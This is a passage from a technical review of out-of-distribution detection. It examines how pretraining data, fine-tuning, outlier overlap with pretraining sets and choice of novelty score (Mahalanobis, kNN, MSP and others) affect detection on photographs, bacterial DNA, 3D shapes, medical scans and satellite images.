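All four have similar ImageNet accuracy and similar results on NINCO, but three accept at least half of the synthetic images. When Müller and Hein scored the same networks by their highest output before the softmax (MaxLogit), each accepted fewer than 1% of these images. The features therefore contain the information needed to reject them, and the failure comes from how the Mahalanobis distance uses the features. Müller and Hein suggest that a larger weight decay gives the feature space a more suitable structure and that a small learning rate preserves it, but they didn't test this explanation.

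Fine-tuning improved NINCO results with the Mahalanobis score for every checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but some gains were small. This supports the advice to fine-tune when the known classes have labels, though the learning rate should be low.

The results for CLIP are harder to reconcile. Müller and Hein's CLIP-based encoders often accepted more than 90% of outliers with the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training, which relies on cosine similarity, gives the features a structure that doesn't suit such distances. But Janiak and colleagues' CLIP-based encoders were among the better ones in their study, at 40.2% and 33.5%, so CLIP pretraining alone can't be the cause. Their encoders used a different caption dataset and different fine-tuning, either of which might account for the gap.

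The best detector also depends on the setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trained networks on four small-image datasets with three loss functions and compared many novelty scores. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best on near-OOD images. With fine-tuned ViTs, the best scores mostly measured how badly a few main directions reconstruct the feature vector.

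They related these rankings to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to shrink towards one point per class, with the points spread evenly. Networks with similar degrees of collapse tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. A simple model trained only on collapse measurements from one convolutional architecture could then shortlist detectors for another. The average gap between the best detector on that shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice.

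Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't vary the pretraining data, so their study doesn't show how much the data contribute. It does suggest reading the encoder comparisons above with caution, because if two encoders suit different scores, testing both with the Mahalanobis distance partly measures how well each one fits that distance. In the EVA-02 results, for example, the best choice of labels changes with the score.

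### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

More pretraining data usually make a network more accurate at classifying the known classes. Across the 21 encoders for which Janiak and colleagues list accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and the share of outliers accepted by the ordinary Mahalanobis score is about −0.5. More accurate encoders tend to detect outliers better, but accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so it does not fully explain the gains, and a user cannot rely on it alone to choose an encoder.

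Janiak and colleagues write that a large gap in accuracy, often of more than 10 points, doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Only one pair of encoders in their list differs by that much, a small ViT at 75.8% and a large CLIP-based encoder at 86.1%. In that pair, the more accurate encoder accepts 29.7% of outliers, while the other accepts 51.0%.

A better example for their case is the base-size ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is 78.5% accurate and accepts 35.7% of outliers. The large DeiT3 is 7.2 points more accurate and accepts 36.6%. But the ViT's accuracy looks too low. In Müller and Hein's pool, every ViT with the same pretraining and patch size that was trained with any augmentation reached at least 81.5%, and most were near 84%. Janiak and colleagues may have prepared the images in a way that didn't suit this model. If so, the real gap in accuracy is much smaller. The same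 problem could affect the detection figures for their other ViTs.

The family pairs are more convincing evidence that higher accuracy doesn't explain the link between pretraining data and detection. The extra training raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.4 points for ViT, 1.5 for DeiT3 and 0.7 for CLIP, while the share of outliers accepted fell by 6 to 10 points.

How closely accuracy and detection agree also depends on the score and the outliers. Among Müller and Hein's encoders trained only on ImageNet-1K, accuracy correlated strongly with MaxLogit's performance on NINCO (an absolute correlation of 0.88). The correlation disappeared with the Mahalanobis score on the unit tests. One encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with 79.4% accuracy, rejected nearly every synthetic image, while another, with 84.5% accuracy, accepted more than half of them. However, the less accurate encoder accepted 51.1%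 of the NINCO images, so it was no better overall.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues that compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different settings, using 21 detectors. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original training method, then fell slightly for methods that raise accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. A more accurate network can therefore be slightly worse for novelty detection even when the training images are the same.

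Accuracy on the pretraining task is a better guide to novelty detection when the training settings are right. When Müller and Hein looked only at encoders with the larger weight decay and the smaller learning rate, higher accuracy went with fewer accepted NINCO images (a correlation of −0.72). They recommend pretraining on ImageNet-21K with the larger weight decay, keeping the checkpoint with the highest ImageNet-21K validation accuracy, and fine-tuning it with a small learning rate.

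## Had the pretrained models already seen the test outliers?

ImageNet-21K includes labelled photographs of horses and trucks. When CIFAR-100 is the known dataset and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, a detector built on an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21K has to flag horses and trucks as novel. A high score may then come from generally better features or from the encoder's earlier training on the outlier classes. Such overlap is common in the standard benchmarks. The limited evidence suggests that it doesn't explain most of the improvement in distance-based detection, but nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment on images by pretraining the same encoder with and without the outlier classes.

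### Images, classes and content

Pretraining data can overlap with the test outliers to three degrees. At worst, the data contain the test images themselves, and the encoder may have memorised them. More often, the data contain other labelled images of the same classes, so the encoder has been trained to tell foxes from dogs even though it has never processed the particular fox photograph in the test set. In the mildest case, the data contain similar images without labels, such as photographs of foxes in a large web collection, and the encoder may still learn features that distinguish foxes.

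Captions, such as those in CLIP's training data, fall between labels and no labels, because many of them name the object in the picture. An unlabelled collection can also contain the test images, so it is best to check separately whether the pretraining data included those images and whether it included labels.

### Where the benchmark outliers come from

ImageNet's builders took their classes from WordNet, collected images for each one from the web, and had people check them. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21K includes general categories as well as specific ones. It therefore has classes for everyday things, including counterparts of all ten CIFAR-10 classes and most CIFAR-100 classes. The CIFAR photographs come from a separate collection, so the overlap in the CIFAR tests is mainly between labelled classes rather than individual images.

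SSB-hard is a more serious case. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, from classes chosen by their distance from ImageNet-1K's classes in the WordNet tree. An encoder pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has probably trained on these images, with their labels. ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD also take their outliers from ImageNet-21K.

NINCO has much less direct overlap. Of its 64 classes, 35 come from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs whose builders selected species that ImageNet-21K lacks. Another 8 come from Flickr and similar websites, 7 from a dataset of dishes (Food-101), 4 from Caltech-101, 4 from a dataset of objects in nursing homes, 3 from Places and 2 from new iNaturalist searches. Only one comes from ImageNet-21K. But classes whose images come from elsewhere can still appear in ImageNet-21K, as donuts and spaghetti do.

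Pretraining on labelled images of an outlier class may not help a detector reject that class, as one of NINCO's hardest classes shows. ImageNet-21K has a class for fur seals, and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K classified 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions, a known class from ImageNet-1K. Yet when Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K and given an ImageNet-1K classifier, the detector accepted 98% of the fur seals as known. Pretraining had taught the model to tell fur seals from sea lions, but either fine-tuning had weakened that distinction or the Mahalanobis distance gave it too little weight.

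The self-supervised encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without class labels, but both probably saw many of the SSB-hard images during training. DINOv2's training set included ImageNet-21K, along with web images selected because they resembled images in existing datasets, including ImageNet-21K. DINOv3's training set came mainly from public Instagram posts, chosen to cover a wide range of content, but it also included ImageNet.

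### Does pretraining help more with the classes it covers?

If overlap were the main reason that ImageNet-21K pretraining works, the improvement should be larger for outlier classes that ImageNet-21K contains. Bitterwolf and colleagues split the NINCO classes by whether ImageNet-21K contains them and reported results for each group. Their results include six network designs: a ViT, SwinV2, ConvNeXt, EfficientNetV2 and two DeiT3 models with different image sizes. Each design has one version pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table shows by how many percentage points pretraining lowered the share of outliers accepted, averaged over the six designs.

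| Score | Classes outside ImageNet-21K | Classes in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| kNN | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 17.7 | 10.4 |

With all three distances, pretraining helped at least as much on the classes it didn't cover as on those it did. But MSP improved nearly twice as much on the covered classes, so overlap may well matter for detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence.

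The ViT, which gave the best results overall, is an important exception to the averages. Under the Mahalanobis score, it improved more on the covered classes, where the share it accepted fell from 60.6% to 26.8%. On the other classes, the share fell from 56.6% to 31.7%, which is still a large improvement. By contrast, pretraining made SwinV2 and EfficientNetV2 slightly worse on the covered classes and better on the rest.

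Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the two groups of classes don't respond substantially differently to pretraining, but they advise caution because the groups differ in difficulty and size (9 classes against 55). Comparing improvements instead of raw scores partly corrects for the difference in difficulty, but two or three unusual classes could still change the smaller group's average considerably. A species that ImageNet-21K lacks may also have close relatives there, so these results are better evidence about the effect of seeing a labelled class in pretraining than about the effect of seeing similar content.

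### Outliers that resemble the pretraining data

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested the effect of overlap by choosing outliers that resembled the pretraining data in both class and visual style. Such overlap concerned them because pretraining images increasingly come from the web, as do the images that people submit to online services, including those that a malicious user might choose on purpose.

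All the encoders in their main experiments had been pretrained on ImageNet-1K, some with labels and some without. As outliers, they used held-out photographs from ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, excluding any classes that matched the known ones. The encoders had therefore trained on other images from the outlier classes, but not on the test images. They compared these results with those for outliers from the other CIFAR dataset, whose low-resolution images look quite unlike ImageNet photographs.

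They kept each encoder frozen, trained a linear probe (a linear classifier on its features) to recognise the known classes, and used MSP as the score. The table gives the results with CIFAR-100 as the known dataset. BYOL, SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO are self-supervised methods.

| Encoder | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 outliers | AUROC, ImageNet-30 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 73.8% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
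| ResNet-50, BYOL | 76.5% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 76.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S, with labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| ViT-S, iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

Against CIFAR-10, the encoders of each design are within 5 points of one another. Against ImageNet-30, the supervised ResNet-50 is 31 points ahead of MoCo v2, which performs no better than chance, and the supervised ViT is at least 33 points ahead of the other two ViTs. Classification accuracy doesn't explain these gaps, since four of the five self-supervised encoders classified CIFAR-100 better than their supervised counterparts.

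Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of training arranges the outliers. ImageNet-30, for example, includes acorns. Supervised pretraining pulls the photographs of acorns into a compact group that is unlikely to lie inside the region of a known class. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't train the model to group them, so they are scattered, and some may land where the probe confidently predicts a mushroom or a pear. This explanation is plausible, but they illustrate it with a drawing and don't measure how scattered the features are.

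They also argue that the pretraining is at fault, not MSP, because MoCo v2 did badly with every detector they applied to the linear probe. With five alternatives to MSP, its AUROC on ImageNet-30 ranged from 17.2% to 63.7%. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer network didn't help either. SwAV's results weaken this argument, because its performance depended heavily on the detector. DICE, a detector that removes the contribution of unimportant features, raised SwAV's AUROC from 71.7% to 96.7%, only 2 points below the supervised encoder with the same detector.

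Another test helps separate the effect of class overlap from that of visual style. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, Miyai and colleagues added outliers from iNaturalist and SUN, which look like ImageNet photographs but belong to other classes. The table gives the AUROC with MSP.

| ResNet-50 encoder | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 95.8% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| BYOL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 88.4% |
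| SwAV | 81.1% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |

The supervised encoder did 6 to 8 points better on the classes it had learned with labels, whereas SwAV did 6 to 8 points worse on them and MoCo v2 did 4 to 9 points worse. Any difference in difficulty between the three outlier sets can't explain why SwAV's scores on them fall in the opposite order to the supervised encoder's. Labelled overlap seems to have helped, while overlap without labels didn't help and may have hurt. About half of MoCo v2's deficit remains on iNaturalist and SUN, so part of it is unrelated to ImageNet's classes.

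Fine-tuning the whole network on CIFAR-10 nearly removed the differences. MoCo v2's AUROC on ImageNet-30 rose from 69.4% to 93.0%, and the supervised encoder's rose from 95.8% to 97.1%. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the networks forgetting what they had learned about the outliers in pretraining. The ordinary benefit of fine-tuning could equally explain it, and they didn't test which explanation is right.

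Miyai and colleagues found the same weakness in CLIP. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and a linear probe, a base-size CLIP model had an AUROC of 68.0% on ImageNet-30, compared with 93.4% for a supervised ViT. A version of CLIP pretrained on two billion captioned images reached 73.5%. Because CLIP's training data are broad, they treat nearly all natural photographs as overlapping with them. This describes the data reasonably, but it leaves no non-overlapping natural photographs for comparison, so the CLIP results can't show that overlap causes the weakness.

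### Sharp outliers and blurred known images

They proposed dropping the probe and applying the kNN score to the frozen features. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset and ImageNet-30 as the outliers, this raised MoCo v2 from 49.2% to 100.0%. However, a distance could separate these two datasets by sharpness alone, because the CIFAR photographs were blurry after being enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels, while the ImageNet photographs were sharp.

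Barkley and colleagues later avoided this problem by first shrinking every image to 32 × 32 pixels. Miyai and colleagues did the same for their low-resolution outliers, but not for the ImageNet ones. Their other results give some idea of how much the difference matters. In the table, ImageNet-20 is a second set of held-out ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, a few of which are also in ImageNet-30.

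| Known data and outliers | With labels, MSP | With labels, kNN | MoCo v2, MSP | MoCo v2, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-30 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-30 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Food-101, ImageNet-30 | 93.6% | 99.9% | 68.7% | 99.8% |
| Caltech-101, ImageNet-20 | 97.5% | 97.9% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 81.6% | 84.8% | 77.0% |

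In the last row, both datasets are equally blurry, and kNN is 7 to 8 points worse than MSP. Across all four ResNet-50 encoders, kNN scored between 77% and 84% on this pair. Sharpness may explain the perfect scores, but so may content, because CIFAR-100 is much closer in content to CIFAR-10 than most of the ImageNet classes are. Miyai and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the encoders have too little information about such low-resolution images. Shrinking the ImageNet outliers to 32 × 32 pixels would have been a simple way to test the sharpness explanation.

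Caltech-101 is a fairer test because, like ImageNet, it consists of ordinary photographs of objects. Across seven encoders, kNN scored between 96.2% and 98.6% on it, improving MoCo v2 by 11 points but the supervised ResNet-50 by only 0.4. So using distances removes most of the disadvantage of self-supervised encoders even without the shortcut, but the near-perfect CIFAR results exaggerate how well these encoders detect unfamiliar content. Food-101 is also free of the shortcut, and kNN scored above 99.7% on it, but plates of food are easy to tell from acorns and revolvers.

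With MSP, the gap between the supervised and self-supervised encoders remains large on Food-101, at 93.6% for the supervised encoder and 68.7% for MoCo v2. If the gap came only from blurred known images, it should disappear on this dataset.

In practice, the type of outlier isn't known in advance, so Miyai and colleagues also tested ViM, which combines the features with the classifier's outputs. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, ViM scored about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-30 for all four encoders.

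### Encoders with the same overlap

Another way to study overlap is to compare models pretrained on the same data. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the large BiT network and ViT-B, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-100. The two had similar accuracy, but their AUROCs against CIFAR-10 were 90.1% and 95.5%. Their pretraining data covered the outlier classes equally, so overlap alone can't explain the difference. Overlap also doesn't guarantee a good result, since the small BiT network had the same overlap and still fell short of the best earlier method.

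This rules out only the simplest version of the objection. Overlap could still contribute to the transformer's lead if a transformer learns more than a convolutional network from the same labelled photographs of horses and trucks. Testing this would require pretraining both networks without those classes and checking whether the gap between them shrinks.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) supports the same limited conclusion. The training recipe alone changed how well its 56 ResNet-50 networks detected outliers, though these networks had no separate pretraining stage.

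### Bacteria discovered after the cut-off

For photographs, it is hard to be sure that an outlier class is absent from the pretraining data. This is easier in genomics, because each class of bacteria has a date of discovery. Fort and colleagues used a benchmark in which the known data are DNA sequences from 10 classes discovered before 2011. The validation outliers come from 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test outliers come from another 60 discovered after 2016. Each input is a string of 250 letters, one for each base (A, C, G or T).

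The task matters because about 60% to 80% of the sequences in real bacterial data can come from unknown classes. It is also difficult. The earlier detector, a convolutional network trained on the 10 known classes, had an AUROC of 64.8% with the Mahalanobis score and 65.8% with MSP.

Fort and colleagues replaced it with a transformer pretrained like the language model BERT. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a hidden 15% of the letters in each sequence from the rest, which requires no class labels. They then fine-tuned the whole network to classify sequences into the 10 known classes. The AUROC rose to 77.5% with the Mahalanobis score and 73.5% with MSP, and classification accuracy rose from 85.9% to 89.8%.

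Here the encoder had no pretraining data from the test classes, with or without labels, so the improvement can't come from such overlap. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture, because the new detector changed both and there was no transformer without pretraining to compare it with. Fort and colleagues also added the unlabelled validation data to the pretraining set to improve performance. Those data included the 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the encoder had learned from many novel bacteria, though not the ones in the test. They also used the validation outliers to select the best version of the network.

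Including other novel classes in pretraining may be realistic, since a laboratory could pretrain on its own unlabelled sequences, most of which may come from unknown bacteria. But it makes the result less relevant to a system that has only the known data and a general-purpose encoder. Bacteria discovered later may also share long stretches of DNA with those discovered earlier, so the pretraining data may resemble the test outliers even if they have no classes in common.

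Another result suggests that the new features reflect real biological differences. Fort and colleagues estimated the genetic distance from each test class to the nearest known class. This distance had no relation to the AUROC for the convolutional network's Mahalanobis scores. With the pretrained transformer, genetically more distant classes tended to be easier to detect, as they should be if the score is a useful measure of novelty.

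The improved detector was still unreliable. To catch 95% of the outliers, it wrongly flagged 68% of the known sequences, compared with 78% for the convolutional network.

### Removing the outlier classes from pretraining

The most direct test would be to pretrain an encoder twice, with and without the outlier classes, and compare the detectors. No published study seems to do this for images. In their 2019 experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the known classes from the pretraining data instead. The closest example is *OpenPatch* (Rabino, Alliegro and colleagues, 2023), which studied three-dimensional shapes.

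Rabino and colleagues' detectors represent each object as a point cloud, a set of points on its surface. The known objects are synthetic models, and the test objects are scans of real objects. In pretraining, the encoder learned to classify about 47,000 shapes from 1,156 classes. The researchers then removed every class that matched or was related to a known or test class, and repeated the pretraining. The table gives the AUROC averaged over two choices of known classes.

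| Score | All classes in pretraining | Related classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 60.6% | 62.8% |
| EVM | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenPatch | 72.0% | 67.1% |

The two plain distances improved by 2 to 5 points without the overlap. EVM, which fits a different kind of statistical distribution to the features, and OpenPatch, which compares small parts of an object with parts of the known objects, each lost 5 points. Nearly all of OpenPatch's loss came from one of the two choices of known classes, where its AUROC fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. With the other choice, it fell by about a point.

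Rabino and colleagues attribute the drop for OpenPatch mostly to the smaller pretraining set. They may be right, but a smaller set should also have hurt the plain distances, which improved. The experiment can't isolate the effect of outlier overlap, because removing the known classes may have made the features worse for reasons unrelated to the outliers. The scores are also so close to chance that differences of a few points may mean little. At most, the results are evidence against the idea that distance-based detectors fail without overlap.

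They also point out that if every detector uses the same encoder, all of them can benefit from any overlap, so their ranking may still be fair even if the absolute scores are too high. This doesn't help with comparisons between encoders, which most of the evidence about pretrained features depends on.

### New to the task or new to the encoder?

Researchers disagree about whether overlap invalidates a test. Zhang and colleagues list leaking information about the test outliers as a common mistake in evaluating detectors. Their examples are methods that use those outliers to train the model or tune its settings. By this standard, testing an ImageNet-21K encoder on SSB-hard could count as the same mistake, even though nobody chose the pretraining data to help with the test.

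*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the same concern about a related task, in which a classifier has to stay accurate when the data change. If pretraining included some of the test data, the classifier's results measure how far the test data differ from the training and pretraining data combined, rather than from the training data alone. Some researchers avoid this problem by training every model from scratch, but that excludes the pretrained models people actually use. The survey describes fair evaluation of pretrained models as an open problem.

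The effect of a leak depends on where it occurs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined tests that label a class as novel even though the encoder was fine-tuned on it and the detector's known data include it. In one such test, the AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance, because the detector quite properly treated the class as known. When the experimenters left the class out of both stages, the AUROC on the same class rose to 91.1%. The study used documents and text, and its diagnostic test found no leak of this kind in 24 standard pairs of datasets. (It flagged one pair, which the paper attributes to the pair's intrinsic difficulty.)

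Pretraining overlap doesn't add the outliers to the known data. A Mahalanobis or kNN detector measures distance to the horses and ships in its reference set, not to everything in ImageNet-21K, so pretraining on foxes doesn't make a fox count as known. But it may give the encoder better features for telling foxes from dogs, which would make the fox easier to reject.

The opposing view is that this is what pretraining is for. An outlier is usually defined as anything outside the known classes, regardless of what the encoder was trained on. If an app identifies the native birds of a nature reserve, an escaped parrot is an outlier because parrots aren't among the app's known classes, even if the encoder was trained on thousands of parrot images.

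The human test by Fort and colleagues supports the same point. They relied on a lifetime's familiarity with both sets of classes to sort CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, yet nobody would call their AUROC of 96% invalid. They compare this familiarity to what large transformers gain from broad pretraining. Miyai and colleagues add that many real inputs will resemble the pretraining data, so a benchmark without any overlap would leave out an important part of what detectors have to handle.

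Which view is right depends on what the detector is for. A photo service that wants to reject irrelevant uploads mostly needs to recognise familiar things that don't belong, and a test whose outliers overlap with the pretraining data is a fair guide to that. A biologist looking for undescribed species needs to know how well the detector works on things that no pretraining set could have contained, and a high score on SSB-hard from an ImageNet-21K encoder could be badly misleading about that.

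Splitting the results by overlap, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did with NINCO, would serve both users. For the biologist, a benchmark could also select outliers by date, as the bacteria experiment did, using only species described, or products launched, after the encoder's pretraining data were collected.

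## Where do pretrained features help little?

Most of the evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects, where a novel image nearly always shows a new kind of object. Encoders pretrained on web photographs suit that task. They do worse when novelty means something else, such as a different type of skin lesion or an unusual facial expression, and a change of camera can make ordinary images score as novel. Some researchers argue that distance from the known data is the wrong thing to measure.

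### Medical and satellite images

In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) compared several novelty scores on medical images, using features from a small, frozen, general-purpose ViT. For their own score, also called MaRS, they trained a small network to compress and rebuild the known feature vectors. If a feature vector z is rebuilt as ẑ, the residual r = z − ẑ is the part the network couldn't reproduce. The score is the Mahalanobis distance rᵀS⁻¹r, where S is now the covariance of the residuals. The table gives the AUROC.

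| Known data | Outliers | MSP | kNN | Mahalanobis++ | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells (MIDOG) | Images from other scanners | 46.7% | 90.9% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Tumour cells (MIDOG) | Other cancers and species | 48.9% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 71.6% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Non-melanocytic skin lesions | Melanocytic skin lesions | 49.0% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 59.2% |

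Every score is close to chance on the skin lesions, where the outliers are a different kind of lesion. The distances do well at detecting images from new scanners and images of younger patients. However, the adult and child X-rays come from different collections, so the detector may partly respond to how the images were made.

A shortage of data may be one reason, since the known set had only 1,535 varied training images. A covariance is hard to estimate from so few images, but the kNN score doesn't use one and did no better. The encoder may lack the features that separate the two groups of lesions, or it may have them but the distances give them too little weight. A classifier trained on both groups would help decide between these explanations, but Di Salvo and colleagues didn't report one.

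A larger encoder didn't reliably help either. On the X-ray and skin tests, Mahalanobis++ generally did worse with base-size models, including DINOv3, than with small ones. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a covariance for twice as many features. On ordinary photographs, though, larger DINOv3 encoders had detected near-OOD images much better than smaller ones.

*Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (Schulthess and Konukoglu, 2025) studies the related task of finding the diseased parts of a scan. Its comparison includes two detectors that store features from small regions of healthy scans and score each new region by its distance to the stored ones. PatchCore uses features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, and AnomalyDINO uses features from DINOv2.

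The table also gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the share of flagged pixels that are diseased, averaged over thresholds. Both measures treat each pixel as a separate input.

| Scans | PatchCore, AUROC | AnomalyDINO, AUROC | PatchCore, AUPR | AnomalyDINO, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 98.3% | 97.7% | 67.4% | 58.7% |
| Retina | 97.1% | 94.0% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
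| Liver CT | 96.7% | 97.2% | 5.7% | 17.9% |

DINOv2 learned from far more images than the ResNet, but AnomalyDINO, the detector that uses it, outperforms the ResNet-based detector only on the liver scans. The two detectors differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. The liver results also show that AUROC can overstate how well a detector works. AnomalyDINO's AUROC there is 97.2%, but most of the pixels it flags are healthy, probably because lesions cover so little of the image.

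Schulthess and Konukoglu replaced the store of features with the centres of 120 to 150 clusters. On the brain scans, this cut memory from 33 GB to 1.6 GB, made detection about ten times as fast, and lowered AUROC by 1.5 points. They conclude that DINOv2's features are useful for medical images even though it was trained on natural ones. That seems right, but neither study tested an encoder pretrained on medical images, so the results don't show how much such pretraining would add. Di Salvo and colleagues leave that to future work.

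Satellite photographs are at least as difficult for CLIP. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) divides 62 types of building and land use evenly into known and outlier classes. Nine CLIP-based detectors had AUROCs between 51.4% and 56.4%. Without adaptation, CLIP classified only 20% to 23% of the known images correctly, so it had a poor basis for detecting unfamiliar classes.

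On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, CLIP identified at most 15% of images of known species correctly, but MCM, which compares an image with the known class names, reached an AUROC of 76.4%. The outliers included empty frames, which may be easier to recognise than a new species. Learning better prompts with CoOp raised classification accuracy to about 41% but lowered the AUROC to 71.4%. All nine detectors tested rely on text, so measuring the distance to known images might work better, as it did when Bolluyt and Comaniciu classified tumour cells.

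### Features that record too much

Detection can be poor even when an encoder captures the relevant difference, if it also captures too many irrelevant ones. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue in *No Free Lunch* that, as a result, richer features eventually make detection worse unless something directs the detector to the relevant ones.

Their theoretical example has d independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the known data. Outliers differ only in the first feature, whose mean is Δ. The score is the squared distance from the centre. For known data it averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and for outliers it averages d + Δ². The gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations of the known data, is

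Δ² / √(2d)

so it shrinks as irrelevant features accumulate. With Δ = 4, the AUROC is over 99% for one feature, about 77% for 100 and about 61% for 768. The Mahalanobis score can't correct this, because every direction already has the same variance.

Real features are neither independent nor equally variable, so Reiss and colleagues also tested the idea on a medical dataset with eight measurements per patient. They used a kNN score to detect diabetes, with healthy patients as the known data. As they added measurements in order of relevance, detection improved up to the fourth and then got steadily worse.

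For images, they compared the kNN score with a linear classifier that used the same features but was trained with examples of the outliers, so it could learn which features mattered. In each test, the known images shared one value of an attribute, such as a happy expression, and images with any other value counted as outliers. The table gives the AUROC of both methods with a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO.

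| Images | What makes an outlier | kNN | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RaFD) | Different person | 100% | 100% |
| Faces (RaFD) | Different expression | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | Different hair colour | 58.5% | 87.1% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | Different beard style | 60.6% | 94.2% |
| Cars (Cars3D) | Different car | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cars (Cars3D) | Different camera height | 77.4% | 83.7% |

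The features contain much information about expressions and beards, but the kNN score barely changes with either. Pictures of different people with the same expression are probably much farther apart than pictures of one person with different expressions. If the known data contain many people, an unfamiliar expression adds little to a distance that already varies widely.

However, the classifier has an unfair advantage because its training data included outliers. It might beat a distance-based detector even with perfectly chosen features, so we can't attribute the whole gap to irrelevant features.

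The image results also don't show that richer features make detection worse. On facial expressions, CSI, which learned only from the known images, scored 53.8% with kNN and 66.0% with the linear classifier. DINO scored 6 points higher with kNN and 23 points higher with the classifier. kNN didn't use most of the extra information, but it wasn't harmed by it. Only in the diabetes test did detection get worse as features were added.

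Fine-tuning the encoder on labels can help if the labels describe the kind of novelty that matters. In a further test, the outliers were faces with an expression that none of the known faces had. The kNN score was 54.7% with frozen ImageNet features. Fine-tuning on expression labels raised it to 70.8%, but fine-tuning on the people's identities raised it only to 55.3%. When the outliers were new people, fine-tuning on identity raised the score from 97.5% to 99.9%, while fine-tuning on head angle lowered it to 72.8%. Fine-tuning on known classes is therefore risky if the outliers might differ in a way the labels don't describe.

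*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) considers the extreme case of a perfect model that produces whatever features a user requests. The user would still have to choose the smallest set that includes the relevant attribute, without knowing which attribute that is. The paper concludes that no single representation can suit every detection task, however large the model.

This is a problem for a factory that wants to detect any possible defect. It matters less in most experiments on pretrained encoders, where the outliers are new types of object. Researchers in those experiments know in advance that object type is the relevant attribute, and pretraining on object labels or captions already favours it.

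### New cameras and new styles

The difference in sharpness between CIFAR and ImageNet photographs made some outliers too easy to detect. The same sensitivity to appearance causes false alarms when known objects appear in a new style. Researchers call this covariate shift, a change in appearance that leaves the class the same. For example, the features of a blurred photograph of a dog may lie far from those of the sharp photographs in the reference set.

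*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier benchmarks for leaving out known-class images with a changed appearance, or for counting them as outliers. It found that detectors relied heavily on differences in appearance, which works well when outliers come from a visibly different dataset. Performance on near-OOD data dropped significantly when the known test images also changed in appearance.

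Zhang and colleagues adopted this stricter test in OpenOOD v1.5. They kept the outliers for ImageNet-1K but added three sets of images to the known test data. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, ImageNet-R shows the objects in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as a significant challenge for all current approaches.

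This design is limited because only the known images change style. Noda and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which the known images and the outliers come from the same mixture of sources. They first split the ImageNet-1K classes into known and novel groups, separating closely related classes. For example, dalmatians were known and Great Pyrenees were novel. They then added images from the same three altered sets to both groups.

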